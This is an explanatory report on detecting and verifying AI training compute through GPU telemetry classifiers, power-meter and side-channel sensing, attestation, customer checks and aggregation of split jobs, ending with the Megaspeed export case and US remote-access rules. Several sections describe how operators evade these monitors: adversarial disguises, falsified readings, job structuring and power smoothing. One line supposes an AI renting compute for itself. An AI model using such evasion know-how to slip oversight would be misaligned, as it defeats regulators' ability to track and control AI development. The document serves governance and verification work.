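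For each 30-second window, software calculated 166 statistics, such as the average power draw, how much it varied and whether it rose and fell in a regular rhythm. A random forest, a model made up of many decision trees (here 400), then classified the window. Each tree applied a series of yes-or-no tests to the statistics, and the forest combined the results into a probability that the chip was training a model.

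The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of the training, and its false-alarm rate was 3.06%. It did almost as well with only five seconds of data.

A 3% false-alarm rate could still leave an agency with many false alarms to investigate. Suppose it checks 1,000 jobs that customers have declared as inference, and ten are actually training. At these rates it would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about 30 jobs that were declared correctly. The published rates also appear to be for individual windows, not whole jobs. A server that runs only inference has 2,880 half-minute windows a day, and about 88 of them would be flagged as training. An agency could ignore isolated alarms and respond only to sustained ones, but that wouldn't help if some inference workloads resemble training all the time.

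The classifier produces a probability, so its user can also choose how sensitive to make it. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator searching for secret training to accept more false alarms than a provider would, because false alarms could drive away the provider's customers.

### New chips and disguised workloads

An agency would often face chips and workloads that were not in its classifier's training data. Rahman and Tajdari tested for this by training a classifier without part of the data and then testing it on that part.

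| What the classifier had not seen | Share classified correctly |
|---|---:|
| An ordinary workload | 97.6% on average |
| A GPU model | At least 99.4% |
| A type of disguise, with the classifier kept secret | 95.2% on average |
| A type of disguise across several GPUs | 99.6–100% |
| A type of disguise designed with knowledge of the classifier | 43–87% |

The result for new GPU models is encouraging, since an agency could not collect fresh examples every time a chip maker released a product. It may somewhat overstate the classifier's performance, because the classifier had probably seen many of the same workloads on other chips. Variety in the training data mattered a great deal, as classifiers trained on data from a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data centre chips.

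The researchers developed 20 families of disguises over five rounds. In each round, they looked for ways to fool the current classifier and then retrained it on the results. A classifier trained only on undisguised workloads missed some of the disguised ones completely. After retraining, it caught every type of disguise it had seen. For 15 of the 20 families, it caught at least 90% even when the researchers left that family out of the training data.

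The 43–87% range comes from the last round, in which the evader could study the classifier's internal workings. Rahman and Tajdari compare this to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. Attacks in this round fooled the previous version of the classifier up to 94% of the time. This suggests that an agency should guard its classifier closely, keep updating it, and not treat a clean reading as proof. The 43% figure is a rough estimate because it rests on only three variants of one type of disguise.

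When Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. The new results fill part of that gap, but they come from single servers with at most eight GPUs, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. The researchers expect large clusters to be easier to monitor because training across many chips requires distinctive communication between them. This is plausible, and their multi-GPU results support it, but they haven't tested it on thousands of chips.

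The choice of honest workloads may matter more to an agency. The tests did not include inference servers handling many users at once, which are among the most common machines in a commercial AI data centre, so nobody yet knows how often these servers would cause false alarms. The tests also left out chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, as well as evaders who write their own low-level GPU software.

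Ansari warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their computing patterns converge. Some newer training methods have a model generate many answers and then learn from the best ones, so much of the "training" consists of inference.

### What confidential computing hides

A provider can collect all these readings without seeing the customer's code or data, which customers are increasingly able to hide. Confidential computing runs a job inside a protected part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, which keeps its contents secret even from the machine's owner. Nvidia's H100 and recent server processors from Intel and AMD offer this. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, points out that providers' policies also limit their access to customer data.

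With encryption, the provider still has its billing records and can measure electricity and network traffic. The agency should also be able to use the nine readings, as long as the chip continues to report them, because none depends on the contents of memory.

The same technology could let customers prove more than a provider can observe. In attestation, the protected environment produces a signed statement about the job, such as that a developer ran a particular safety test and got a particular result. The agency could check the signature without seeing the model. Heim and colleagues think this could eventually verify which data a developer used, but in 2024 nobody had fully validated it in commercial use.

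Ansari judges that this use of confidential computing still needs research and development. Citing a 2025 source, he reports that the GPU versions did not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Researchers have also repeatedly broken similar protections in Intel's processors, sometimes by exploiting physical side effects of the calculation. An agency should therefore treat a signed statement as strong evidence only if it has reason to trust the particular chip and its software.

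### Whether the readings are genuine

Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on nobody having falsified the readings. This is a reasonable assumption when a customer rents machines from an independent provider, because the customer can change its own workload but the provider controls the underlying system and collects the readings. Several leading AI companies, however, own data centres. A developer that does so controls the software that reports the readings and could send the agency invented numbers.

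Rahman and Tajdari set three conditions for trusting readings from such an operator. The monitoring software must get them from a part of the chip that the operator can't alter. The chip must sign them with a key built into the hardware, in a way that stops anyone from resending old readings. The system must confirm that nobody has replaced the monitoring software or the classifier. Features like these, built into a chip or attached to it so that outsiders can verify or enforce rules, are called hardware-enabled mechanisms.

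Ansari rates 20 such mechanisms and related measures on a four-step scale: deployable now, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. Workload classification is deployable now if customers cooperate and near-term if they try to evade it. Basic attestation is near-term because commercial chips already have some of the parts. The H100, for example, has a secret key fused into it at the factory and checks that its control software has a valid signature. A version that could resist a government with physical access to the chip still needs research.

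Counting operations inside the chip also needs research, and Ansari compares three designs. The cheapest would adapt the performance counters that chips already have, but chipmakers intended these for finding software faults, and an operator could access them through the chip's control software. The second would scatter thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each with a limited allowance of computation that somebody has to renew. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100, but each would be physically exposed. The third would put the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate processor that checks everything going in and out. This would be easier to protect, but nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down.

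Development would take 18 months to four years, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If chip makers had started when Ansari's paper appeared, the mechanisms would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Most accelerators in today's data centres will probably be obsolete by then.

A domestic agency might not need to wait for new protections. Ansari argues that companies trying to avoid reporting rules would mostly attack the software, and that existing protections could deal with many of those attacks if manufacturers enforced them properly. The realistic aim is to make cheating more expensive than compliance and to ensure that an attack by a more capable opponent leaves evidence. In the meantime, sensors outside the chip could provide an independent check.

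Another option is to make large-scale training impossible on certain machines, so the agency has less need to recognise it. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works, describes a prototype that caps the network speed between GPUs. Inference can continue under the cap, but large training runs can't exchange data fast enough. Ansari considers limits built into the chips speculative and limits on external network equipment near-term. He warns that both are becoming less useful because of training methods that need less communication.

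### Capable models below the thresholds

Even perfect readings would not be enough if the agency looked only at jobs above a compute threshold. In a June 2025 report from the research organisation RAND, *Strategies and Detection Gaps in a Game-Theoretic Model of Compute Governance*, Moon and colleagues modelled a developer trying to avoid a regulator's notice and found that monitoring by such thresholds alone could miss capable models. Ansari cites the example of BLOOM, a large language model whose training used 5.8 × 10^23 operations but could appear in the records as 58 unrelated jobs of 10^22 each.

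Some important training jobs are small to begin with. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it originally. Erben and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which developers had another AI model grade a set of answers and used the grades to refine a model with 405 billion parameters. This stage took about 5 × 10^20 operations, or one eighty-thousandth of the original training. A single eight-chip H100 server can perform that many in two days. Average test scores improved only slightly, but Erben and colleagues note that such methods can greatly strengthen particular abilities, including ones that matter for safety.

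The RAND findings count more against the compute formula than against the classifier. A classifier doesn't need a job to be large, and Rahman and Tajdari's evidence comes from the kind of server that could do this work. A classifier could also help the agency reassemble a divided run, because the method in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* depends on each provider recognising the training on its own machines.

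But if the agency lowered its threshold to include such jobs, it would also pick up a huge amount of legitimate training by universities, hospitals and small companies, and the classifier can't distinguish dangerous jobs from harmless ones. Moon and colleagues recommend combining compute monitoring with know-your-customer checks, which can identify who is using the machines and for what purpose, whatever the job's size.

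## Measuring a data centre with sensors its operator does not control

An AI developer that owns its data centre could falsify its chips' readings, so an inspector may prefer to measure something outside the chips. Every calculation uses electricity, and a meter on a power cable can record that use without relying on the operator's hardware or software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that inspectors could add such meters to existing data centres. Inspectors could also put an antenna, a microphone or a thermal camera beside a rack.

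The inspector would still need to know that all the electricity passes through the meter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests packaging that reveals tampering, and inspections for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. The operator might worry that the meter secretly records more than the two sides agreed, so it could examine a random sample of the meters, an idea borrowed from nuclear inspections.

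### From the chip to the grid connection

Electricity reaches a chip in stages. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical route. Power arrives at about 13,800 volts, and a substation on the site lowers the voltage. The power then passes through battery-backed units, which cover short outages, and distribution units, which deliver it to the racks. Circuits near each processor reduce the voltage to about one volt. An inspector can measure at any of these stages, but the signal loses detail further from the chip.

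A single GPU can change its power draw within microseconds, and a fast probe on its power cable can pick up separate parts of a training step. The server's power supply responds more slowly. Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, report that this limits how fast a whole facility's demand can change, to a timescale of about 50 milliseconds. A sensor at the main switchboard gives one reading for the combined demand of thousands of chips. At the grid connection, the inspector can tell that the total has changed but not always why, because a job stopping can look the same as the site switching to its own backup supply.

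Slower changes in power draw still reach the sensor. Jensen and colleagues note that conventional battery-backed units are not designed to smooth swings that last for seconds. This helps an inspector, because training makes a cluster's power draw swing on about that timescale.

The simplest use of a meter would be to compare total energy use with the work the operator has declared. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this on Nvidia A100 accelerators and found that the comparison reveals little. Energy per operation varied by a factor of about 25, depending on the number format and the data. Even an inspector who could confirm the format of the declared work could not, in the worst case, rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's full capacity in that format. The figure fell to 5.9% when the inspector had much more information and could rerun the declared work. On a cluster able to perform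 10^26 operations in the period, that would still leave room for nearly 6 × 10^24 hidden operations, more than half the EU threshold.

### The rhythm of training

A meter that takes frequent readings can also record rapid changes in power. In each training step, accelerators draw much less power while exchanging results than while calculating. No accelerator can start the next step until all have finished, so the whole cluster's demand rises and falls together. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes these swings as a growing problem for operators. Jensen and colleagues estimate that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while calculating and 7 megawatts while exchanging results.

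Inference has no such steady rhythm. An inference server adds and removes users' requests all the time, so its power draw fluctuates irregularly.

There is some evidence that a workload's rhythm can be detected from outside the building. Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe a year of grid measurements, taken by the electricity company Dominion, that contained a data centre rhythm of about 0.40 hertz, or one cycle every two and a half seconds. Engineers first mistook it for a grid stability problem.

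A training job's power swings can repeat much more slowly than about once a second, the rate writers on this subject often give. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of production jobs whose swings repeated at intervals ranging from one second to tens of seconds. In a trace that Jensen and colleagues based on a production job, the largest dips came about every 22 seconds.

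### Following a rhythm that drifts

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) presents a detector for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz. The obvious method is to calculate how strongly the power varies at each frequency and look for a sharp peak. If every training step took exactly one second, the peak would be at 1 hertz.

Real steps vary in length because each one waits for the slowest accelerator, so an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow a whole run for seconds or hours. Over several minutes, this variation spreads the peak across many frequencies until it no longer stands out. In simulations, a test for a fixed peak detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59% when the rhythm typically wandered by 0.1 hertz and 23% when it wandered by 0.4 hertz.

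A Viterbi tracker, a method that engineers have also used in sonar, looks for a peak that moves. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures how far each of 23 frequencies stands out from the typical level. It then finds the path, with one frequency per frame, that gives the highest score:

V = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L₃₆ − J₂ − J₃ − … − J₃₆) ÷ 36

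L is the natural logarithm of the signal's strength at the chosen frequency divided by the median strength in that frame. J is a penalty of one point for every 0.0625-hertz step the chosen frequency has moved since the previous frame.

Suppose a training run speeds up by one frequency step, and its signal is 20 times the median. Following it adds about 3 points (the natural logarithm of 20) and the penalty for moving is only 1, so the best path follows the run. With inference, the strongest frequency jumps at random, and the penalties cancel most of what the tracker could gain by following it. In one simulated inference trace, the best path scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of 0.91. The calculation is quick because the computer keeps only the best path to each frequency at each frame.

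Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of five-minute windows from inference sites would raise a false alarm. When the operator did not try to hide, the tracker detected every training run with up to 0.4 hertz of wander, and 96% of runs with 1.5 hertz, the most extreme setting.

The meter can be simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A meter that filters out fast fluctuations before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range. Some grid instruments already report 30 or 60 times a second, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, so an agency might be able to use the grid company's equipment.

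Utilities' ordinary one-second readings are too slow for the tracker, but they might help detect a training run spread over several sites. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of the variation at several substations follows a single common pattern. For three unrelated sites, the share is about one third, and it approaches 100% as their readings move together. The method can also indicate which sites are involved. The researchers have tested it only on a grid simulator with three data centres, and other common influences, such as cooling cycles, can also raise the share.

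### When the operator tries to hide

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of concealment at 46 settings in total. The tracker still detected at least 95% of training windows at 43 of them. Only one kind often defeated it, and the strongest version hid training in 73% of five-minute windows.

A frontier training run lasts for days or months, so an inspector can combine evidence from many measurement windows. The researchers compared each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated windows from innocent sites and converted it into a multiplier. A score in the top 1% gives a multiplier of about 5, while an average score gives about 0.7. The alarm sounds when the product of the multipliers passes 1,000, and two windows are enough if both score higher than all 5,000 innocent ones.

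The researchers designed this test to have a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run, and it raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days at innocent sites. It caught 44% of the best-hidden runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It would probably have missed almost all of the remaining 13% however long it continued.

Concealment also required more compute. In small-scale training, the version with the 87% detection rate needed 93% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same result. Another version needed 267% more, and the tracker detected every such run within six hours. An operator that needs almost twice as much compute must use more accelerators or run them for longer, which gives the agency more chances to notice through chip counts and other records. But the researchers measured the extra compute on a model with only 30 million parameters, thousands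 of times smaller than a frontier model. Better tuning reduced it from 93% to 81%, and the figure at frontier scale is unknown.

### False matches and missing signals

All these detection rates come from simulated data. The training part of the simulation follows *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which draws on published measurements of AI hardware. In the simulation, training power falls by about 30% during communication, much less than the 80% in Jensen and colleagues' example, so the good results don't depend on an unusually strong signal. The inference part is less certain because Kimpson and colleagues designed it themselves and have not compared it with measurements from a real site. If real inference is more rhythmic than they assumed, the false-alarm rates will be higher.

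Other loads can look like training. In a separate simulation, the researchers tested five non-training loads, including a repetitive non-AI calculation, inference requests arriving at regular intervals and an oscillating power controller. Three classifiers, all more elaborate than the tracker alone, labelled each of these loads as training at least 97% of the time. Power management in a real A100 also caused a fluctuation at 0.31–0.45 hertz. An agency could keep a list of known rhythms for each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their detectors, but it would need access to the site to compile one.

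The tracker can't distinguish permitted training from secret training, so it would be most useful at sites whose operators say they only run inference. In the main tests, one training run used 90% of the site's AI power. A run that used only a small share of the power at a busy inference site could be much harder to detect.

The method cannot follow training with steps longer than about 3.3 seconds, because they repeat too slowly for its frequency range. This would exclude many of the production jobs that Chaudhary and colleagues describe. Kimpson and colleagues say an inspector could extend the range to lower frequencies by using longer frames, but they have not tested this. The method also cannot follow training without synchronised steps, because such training produces no common rhythm.

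Grid rules may weaken the signal even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Power companies dislike large swings in power draw. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, a US utility, limits a site's swings between 0.1 and 5 hertz to 10 megawatts. Chaudhary and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s could produce a main swing of about 25 megawatts. Nvidia has added power-smoothing features to its GB200 chips for the grid's benefit. Jensen and colleagues built a prototype battery system for racks that spreads a sudden 80% drop in power over tens of seconds.

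Moderate smoothing might not make training much harder to detect. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, halving the signal near the training rhythm made almost no difference, while removing at least 90% of it around 1 hertz cut detection to between 45% and 63%. They did not model equipment that flattens the signal completely. If an operator used such equipment, an inspector would have to put a meter between it and the accelerators, or on the batteries, which charge and discharge in the same rhythm. If the batteries are inside the racks, the agency would need many more meters and access to the server rooms.

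### Sensors beside the chip

A sensor on a GPU's power cable avoids most of this smoothing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI computing. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

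The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power at the end of each step, when the GPU updates the model's parameters. Power drops because this work depends mainly on memory speed. Most of the useful signal was below 20,000 hertz, and the classifier did almost as well with only one reading in 256. Even at that reduced rate, the signal is roughly a thousand times too fast for a meter at the grid connection to pick up.

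Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 attempts to disguise training by four methods. For three of them, the classifier detected at least 99% of the training, even when it had no examples of the method. For the fourth, it detected between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule to detect the update raised this to at least 98%, though the researchers added the rule specifically for that method. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

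The 97% figure may not hold elsewhere. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applied the published classifiers to new recordings from the same model of GPU. The version trained on disguised examples labelled every window of prompt reading, a normal part of inference, as training. The basic version made this mistake in 2.4% of windows but completely missed one hidden training run.

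Kimpson tried a different approach that needs no examples of training. The inspector first records the work that the operator has declared, and software then flags anything that differs from those recordings. In a day-long test, it detected all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. There were no false alarms in that half hour, but the sample is so short that the true rate while the GPU is working could be as high as six an hour.

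The approach also depends heavily on the recordings. If they leave out a permitted activity, the alarm may sound almost constantly whenever the GPU does it. Contaminated recordings are more dangerous because the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording sessions, spread them over several days and later check the monitor with known training runs. An alarm means only that the work is undeclared, so harmless computing can also set it off. The tests used one small model on one GPU, while a commercial operator would have far more kinds of work to record.

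### Precision, cost and secrets

| Measuring point | Devices for 10,000 accelerators | Evidence so far | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | A few | Simulations, plus Dominion's record of a 0.40-hertz rhythm | How busy the site is and how long training steps take |
| Rack | About 140, with 72 accelerators in each | None of the studies above tested it | The same for smaller groups of machines |
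| GPU power cable | 10,000 | Tests on single GPUs | Possibly details of the models |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues think a few standard electricity meters might be enough for a whole data centre, whereas precise readings from every chip could require changing the design of thousands of servers. Chip-level measurement also produces far more data. Kimpson's probe took about 200,000 readings a second, or roughly 35 gigabytes a day for one GPU, while a facility meter taking 20 readings a second would produce less than four megabytes a day.

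The agency could reduce the cost by putting probes on a random sample of accelerators. With 100 probes among 10,000 accelerators, it would have a 99% chance of covering at least one accelerator in a hidden job that used 500 of them, but only a 39% chance if the job used 50. It would have to move the probes without warning to keep the sample random. At the rate in Kimpson's test, 100 probes would also raise about 11 false alarms an hour.

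Finer sensors are more likely to expose secrets. Even a facility meter reveals something, because the length of a training step depends partly on the model's size and how the developer has divided up the work. Measurements close to a chip can reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers used such side channels to recover models' designs and parameters, and even to reconstruct users' text. Some of the studies used electromagnetic emissions, which an antenna can pick up without touching the server. An operator would therefore have good reason to object to an antenna beside its racks, even if the agency only wanted to know whether the machines were training.

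A domestic agency could reasonably begin with meters at the grid connections of large sites declared as inference-only. If the meters triggered an alarm that had no satisfactory explanation, inspectors could examine other evidence, such as recorded network traffic, or install probes on some servers for a few weeks.

The probes would not have to keep all their readings. Kimpson's software reduces each five-second window of about a million readings to 25 numbers before determining whether to flag it. A sealed device could do this calculation on site, send the agency only the result and delete the recording.

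## Tracing computing power used through third parties

Sensors and chip readings can show that a cluster is training a model, but the agency needs business records to find out whose model it is. A developer that owns its machines is easy to identify. Many developers use machines that belong to someone else, though, and every contract between the owner and the actual user adds another company for the agency to question.

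### Where the user's name drops out

| Arrangement | Who the provider sees | Record that names the real user |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud rental | The developer | The provider's own customer file |
| Resale | The reseller | The reseller's customer file |
| Overseas subsidiary | A local company | Ownership records for that company |
| Broker | The broker, or a company it introduced | The broker's client file |
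| Contractor | The contractor | The contract to deliver the model |

In a direct rental, the provider loses track of the user only if the customer lies about who it is. In a resale, this can happen even if the customer is honest, because the customer is a real company that sells the capacity to customers of its own. A subsidiary also gives its true name, and the provider can find the parent company if the ownership records are public and up to date. A broker might sign the lease itself or only introduce the two parties for a fee.

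Contract work is probably the hardest to trace. The contractor rents the machines in its own name, trains the model and delivers it to a client who never uses the cluster. The provider's records are accurate, but they name only the contractor, and even reading the code might not reveal the client.

These arrangements can be combined. For example, a developer's foreign subsidiary might hire a contractor, who rents from a reseller. The provider knows the reseller, the reseller knows the contractor, and the contractor knows the subsidiary. The agency would need records from all of them, perhaps in several countries.

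### The steps of a customer check

Banks must identify their clients before opening accounts for them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require similar checks from companies that rent out compute.

A compute threshold would determine which customers to check. Egan and Heim would set it as a total number of operations, because providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. The government would revise the threshold regularly as training became more efficient.

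The provider would then verify the customer's identity. Company registration documents show that a legal entity exists, whereas a payment card and an email address show only that somebody can pay. Egan and Heim want this check partly in case an AI system tries to rent machines for itself.

The next step is to identify the customer's beneficial owners, meaning the people or companies that ultimately own or control it. A US export rule shows how this can work. As the law firm Parker Poe (2026) explains, the rule extends the restrictions on a blacklisted company to any foreign business in which it owns at least 50%, directly or indirectly. Exporters have to trace the ownership themselves and can't just search the blacklist. The government suspended the rule in November 2025 during trade negotiations with China, and the suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. A fixed percentage is easy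 to apply, but a company with a 49% stake may still control the business, so a careful provider would also ask who appoints the directors and who pays the bills.

The customer would also state what it plans to use the computing power for, and the provider could compare this with what the machines appear to be doing. The provider could ask at the same time whether the customer is working for somebody else. A reseller would have to ask its own customers the same questions, or the check would not reach them.

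Finally, Egan and Heim would have the provider keep records and report only customers that match high-risk profiles set by the government. The government could then order the provider to refuse service. Egan and Heim see this as an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after export.

### What US law requires

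In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners. The companies and resellers would also have had to report foreign customers training large models that could help with cyberattacks. This reporting requirement drew on an executive order that President Trump revoked a year later.

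The proposal had not produced a binding duty by June 2026, when the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued for one. Its *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) acknowledges that providers probably know something about their largest customers, but calls this "informal awareness" inadequate without structured verification and reporting.

Congress has focused on Chinese companies that use American chips over the internet. When Egan and Heim wrote, US law restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but not remote access to the same chips elsewhere. A bill introduced in July 2023 would have banned such access. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban, partly because Chinese developers might respond by relying entirely on chips and data centres outside American influence. A later bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would bring remote access under the export-control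 statute. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, sending it to the Senate.

### Adding up related workloads

Checking customers one at a time doesn't stop compute structuring, in which a developer divides or alters its workloads so that none triggers a reporting duty. The term comes from banking, where people break up large payments to avoid reports. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, a 2026 conference paper by Seferis and Fist, proposes a way to detect it. The paper considers developers who split a job into parts that run in sequence or at the same time, and developers who disguise training as other work.

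Each provider first sorts its customers' workloads into three groups. If the customer declares a job as training, the provider accepts that. Otherwise, it compares the job's total compute, its rate of computation and the network speed between servers with three limits. A job above all three counts as training, a job above one or two as potential training, and a job below all three as something else. Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job doesn't help much at this stage, because a developer can add fake activity but can't remove the computation that training needs.

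The limit on total compute has to be well below the legal threshold, or the provider would miss the parts of a job that has been split up. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the paper suggests a limit of 10^24 FLOP. A thousand H100s would reach that in about a month.

Providers then report the large jobs to a central body under a customer identifier, which can be a code instead of a name. For each customer, software checks every period between the start of the earliest job and the end of the last. It adds up jobs that ran in sequence, as well as jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged a lot of data. If the combined compute or rate is too high, an inspector examines the jobs more closely.

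### Five customers, one total

Suppose five companies each rent 10,000 H100s for 60 days, like the customer in the earlier billing example, but each from a different provider. Each uses about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the Californian threshold. Ownership checks then show that the same investor controls all five. Together they have used

5 × (2.1 × 10^25) = 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP,

which is just over the Californian threshold. None of the five providers could have discovered this from its own records.

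The total is a reason to ask questions, but it would not prove a violation. Because utilisation is uncertain, the true figure could be from about 5 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26. The five companies may also have trained five separate models, in which case no model exceeded the threshold. An inspector would want to know whether one company passed a partly trained model to the next, or whether the five clusters exchanged data while they ran.

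The example also depends on ownership checks that are not part of the published algorithm. The algorithm examines one customer identifier at a time, so it would not add together the compute of the five companies if each had its own identifier. They would need to share one identifier assigned to their ultimate owner, and the method would fail if the checks missed that owner. Even accurate checks would miss a developer who hired five unrelated contractors, unless the contractors had to name their client.

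### How much of the method would work today

Seferis and Fist support their method with reasoning but did not test it on real customer records, so its detection and false-alarm rates have not been measured. Whether it would work depends on five assumptions.

| Assumption | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training | Doubtful for runs of 10^26 FLOP |
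| Providers can measure workloads without reading code | Largely holds |
| Providers verify their customers | Partly holds, with no general US duty as of June |
| Providers report large jobs to each other or a central body | Does not hold |
| Developers want a new model within about 18 months | Holds for companies competing at the frontier |

A provider needs only about 5,300 H100s, or roughly eight megawatts of computing equipment, to reach 10^26 FLOP in 18 months. Far more than ten companies could supply that, though the assumption of ten may still be true of the very largest training runs. Seferis and Fist say the exact number of providers doesn't matter. It doesn't affect the arithmetic, but every extra provider is another company that has to join the scheme.

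The number of innocent customers flagged is a bigger problem. The paper would set the limit on computation rate low enough that training a frontier model beneath it would take three to four years. For 10^26 FLOP over three years, that is about 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 2,600 H100s in ordinary use. Any customer above that rate would be referred to an inspector, even if it only runs inference. Each of the five companies in the example would have been at about four times the limit on its own.

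Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections because they expect that few companies can afford frontier training. But the world had about 15 million H100-equivalents in 2026, enough in principle for more than 5,000 customers of that size. The real number is much smaller because the largest companies hold a large share of the chips, but it could still be in the hundreds. An agency would therefore need a quick way to clear customers it already knows.

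The 18-month assumption is sound for a company trying to keep up with its rivals, since a typical training run takes about 100 days. Seferis and Fist consider a developer "effectively safe" if detection forces it to take three years or more, because frontier models will have advanced by then. But they also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, so a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need under 4 × 10^24 in three years. Delay therefore does little to protect against a capability that is dangerous no matter when someone acquires it.

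Monitoring traffic between clusters would no longer work if developers learned to train the parts of a frontier model almost independently, because there would be little traffic to find. The agency would then have to rely on ownership records or signed statements from the chips. Normally, clusters training the same model have to exchange updates about as large as the model itself after every step, or about 800 gigabytes each time for a model with 400 billion parameters. Researchers have reduced this traffic about 500-fold, though only for models of up to a billion parameters on 32 accelerators. Even with that reduction, a 60-day training run of the 400-billion-parameter model might need an 800-gigabyte transfer every 45 minutes or so, assuming one training step for every 16 million tokens, and transfers that large and regular should stand out.

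### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to establish where chips are and who uses them. American officials suspect that it may have routed restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports a separate suspicion that the company sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with the law, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

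The US investigation began in 2024. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list the following month, according to the trade-press report *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The report also describes another company on the US export blacklist as a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that officials visited Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement in June 2025. By November 2026, the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

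The authorities therefore had sales records, an inspection and an interview with the company's chief executive. Yet more than a year later, Megaspeed hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, as the Singapore broadcaster reported in *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Investigators may know more than they have published, but no public evidence shows that anyone has accounted for all the chips.

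A standing agency with a register of clusters and location checks on the chips might have established within days whether machines sold to Megaspeed were still in South-East Asia. Those tools would not have settled the allegation about remote access, because chips used remotely could be exactly where the company said they were. The useful evidence on that allegation would be Megaspeed's customer files and records of who owns those customers.

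On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department filed a notice adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to sell them anything covered by US export rules, and officials will normally refuse it. In the notice, the department cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. The filing came about 18 months after investigators asked for the sales records, long enough for five typical training runs.

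### The November 2026 rule

A week before the listing, the department had released a broader rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide a significant amount of compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

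Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold for a significant amount as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the threshold is about

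12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s.

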